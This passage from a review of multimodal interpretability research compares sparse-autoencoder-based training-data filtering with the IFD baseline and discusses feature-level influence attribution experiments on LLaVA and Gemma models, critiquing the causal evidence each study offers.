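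Filtering by cross-modal weight beat random selection at every proportion on LLaVA-NeXT-7B. It did about as well as IFD, an existing filter for instruction data, although IFD's best score was slightly higher. Lou and colleagues consider their method more efficient because IFD requires training an extra model. But SAE-V also requires training an extra network, the dictionary, so it saves training only for someone who already has one.

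It is less clear that the filters work because they find features shared between images and text, since counting all active features, without regard to images or text, also generally beat random selection. All three scores are sums or counts, so they tend to favour long and detailed examples. Selecting the longest examples would be a simple baseline, and dividing the score by the number of active features would remove part of the advantage of length.

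Lou and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.84 between the trained models' benchmark scores and the average cross-modal weight of their features. This fits their explanation, but better training data could raise both. They never changed a feature inside the model, so their experiment shows that the features are useful for describing data, but not that the model relies on them for its answers.

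Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) connect training data, features and answers more directly in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*. They estimate how giving a training example more weight would change the model's loss on a particular question. They then divide this influence among the features by multiplying each feature's activation by a gradient, much as in the attribution formula above, and trace it to phrases and image regions.

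To test whether these features affect the model's answers, they removed the 256 highest-ranked ones from a Gemma model and counted how many answers changed on GQA. Removing the features ranked highest by influence changed 38.3 per cent of the answers, compared with 8.3 per cent for those ranked highest by activation. How strongly a feature activates is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the answer. But a changed answer can also result from general damage to the model, as with the features Batra and colleagues chose by activity alone, so this experiment too needs a test on unrelated questions.

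Removing the image also changed which training examples seemed to matter. In the most extreme case, the rankings with and without the image had a correlation of −0.80, while the highest correlation between feature rankings was 0.80. Removing features can't confirm the estimates about training examples. That would require retraining the model without the most influential ones and checking whether its answers change as predicted.
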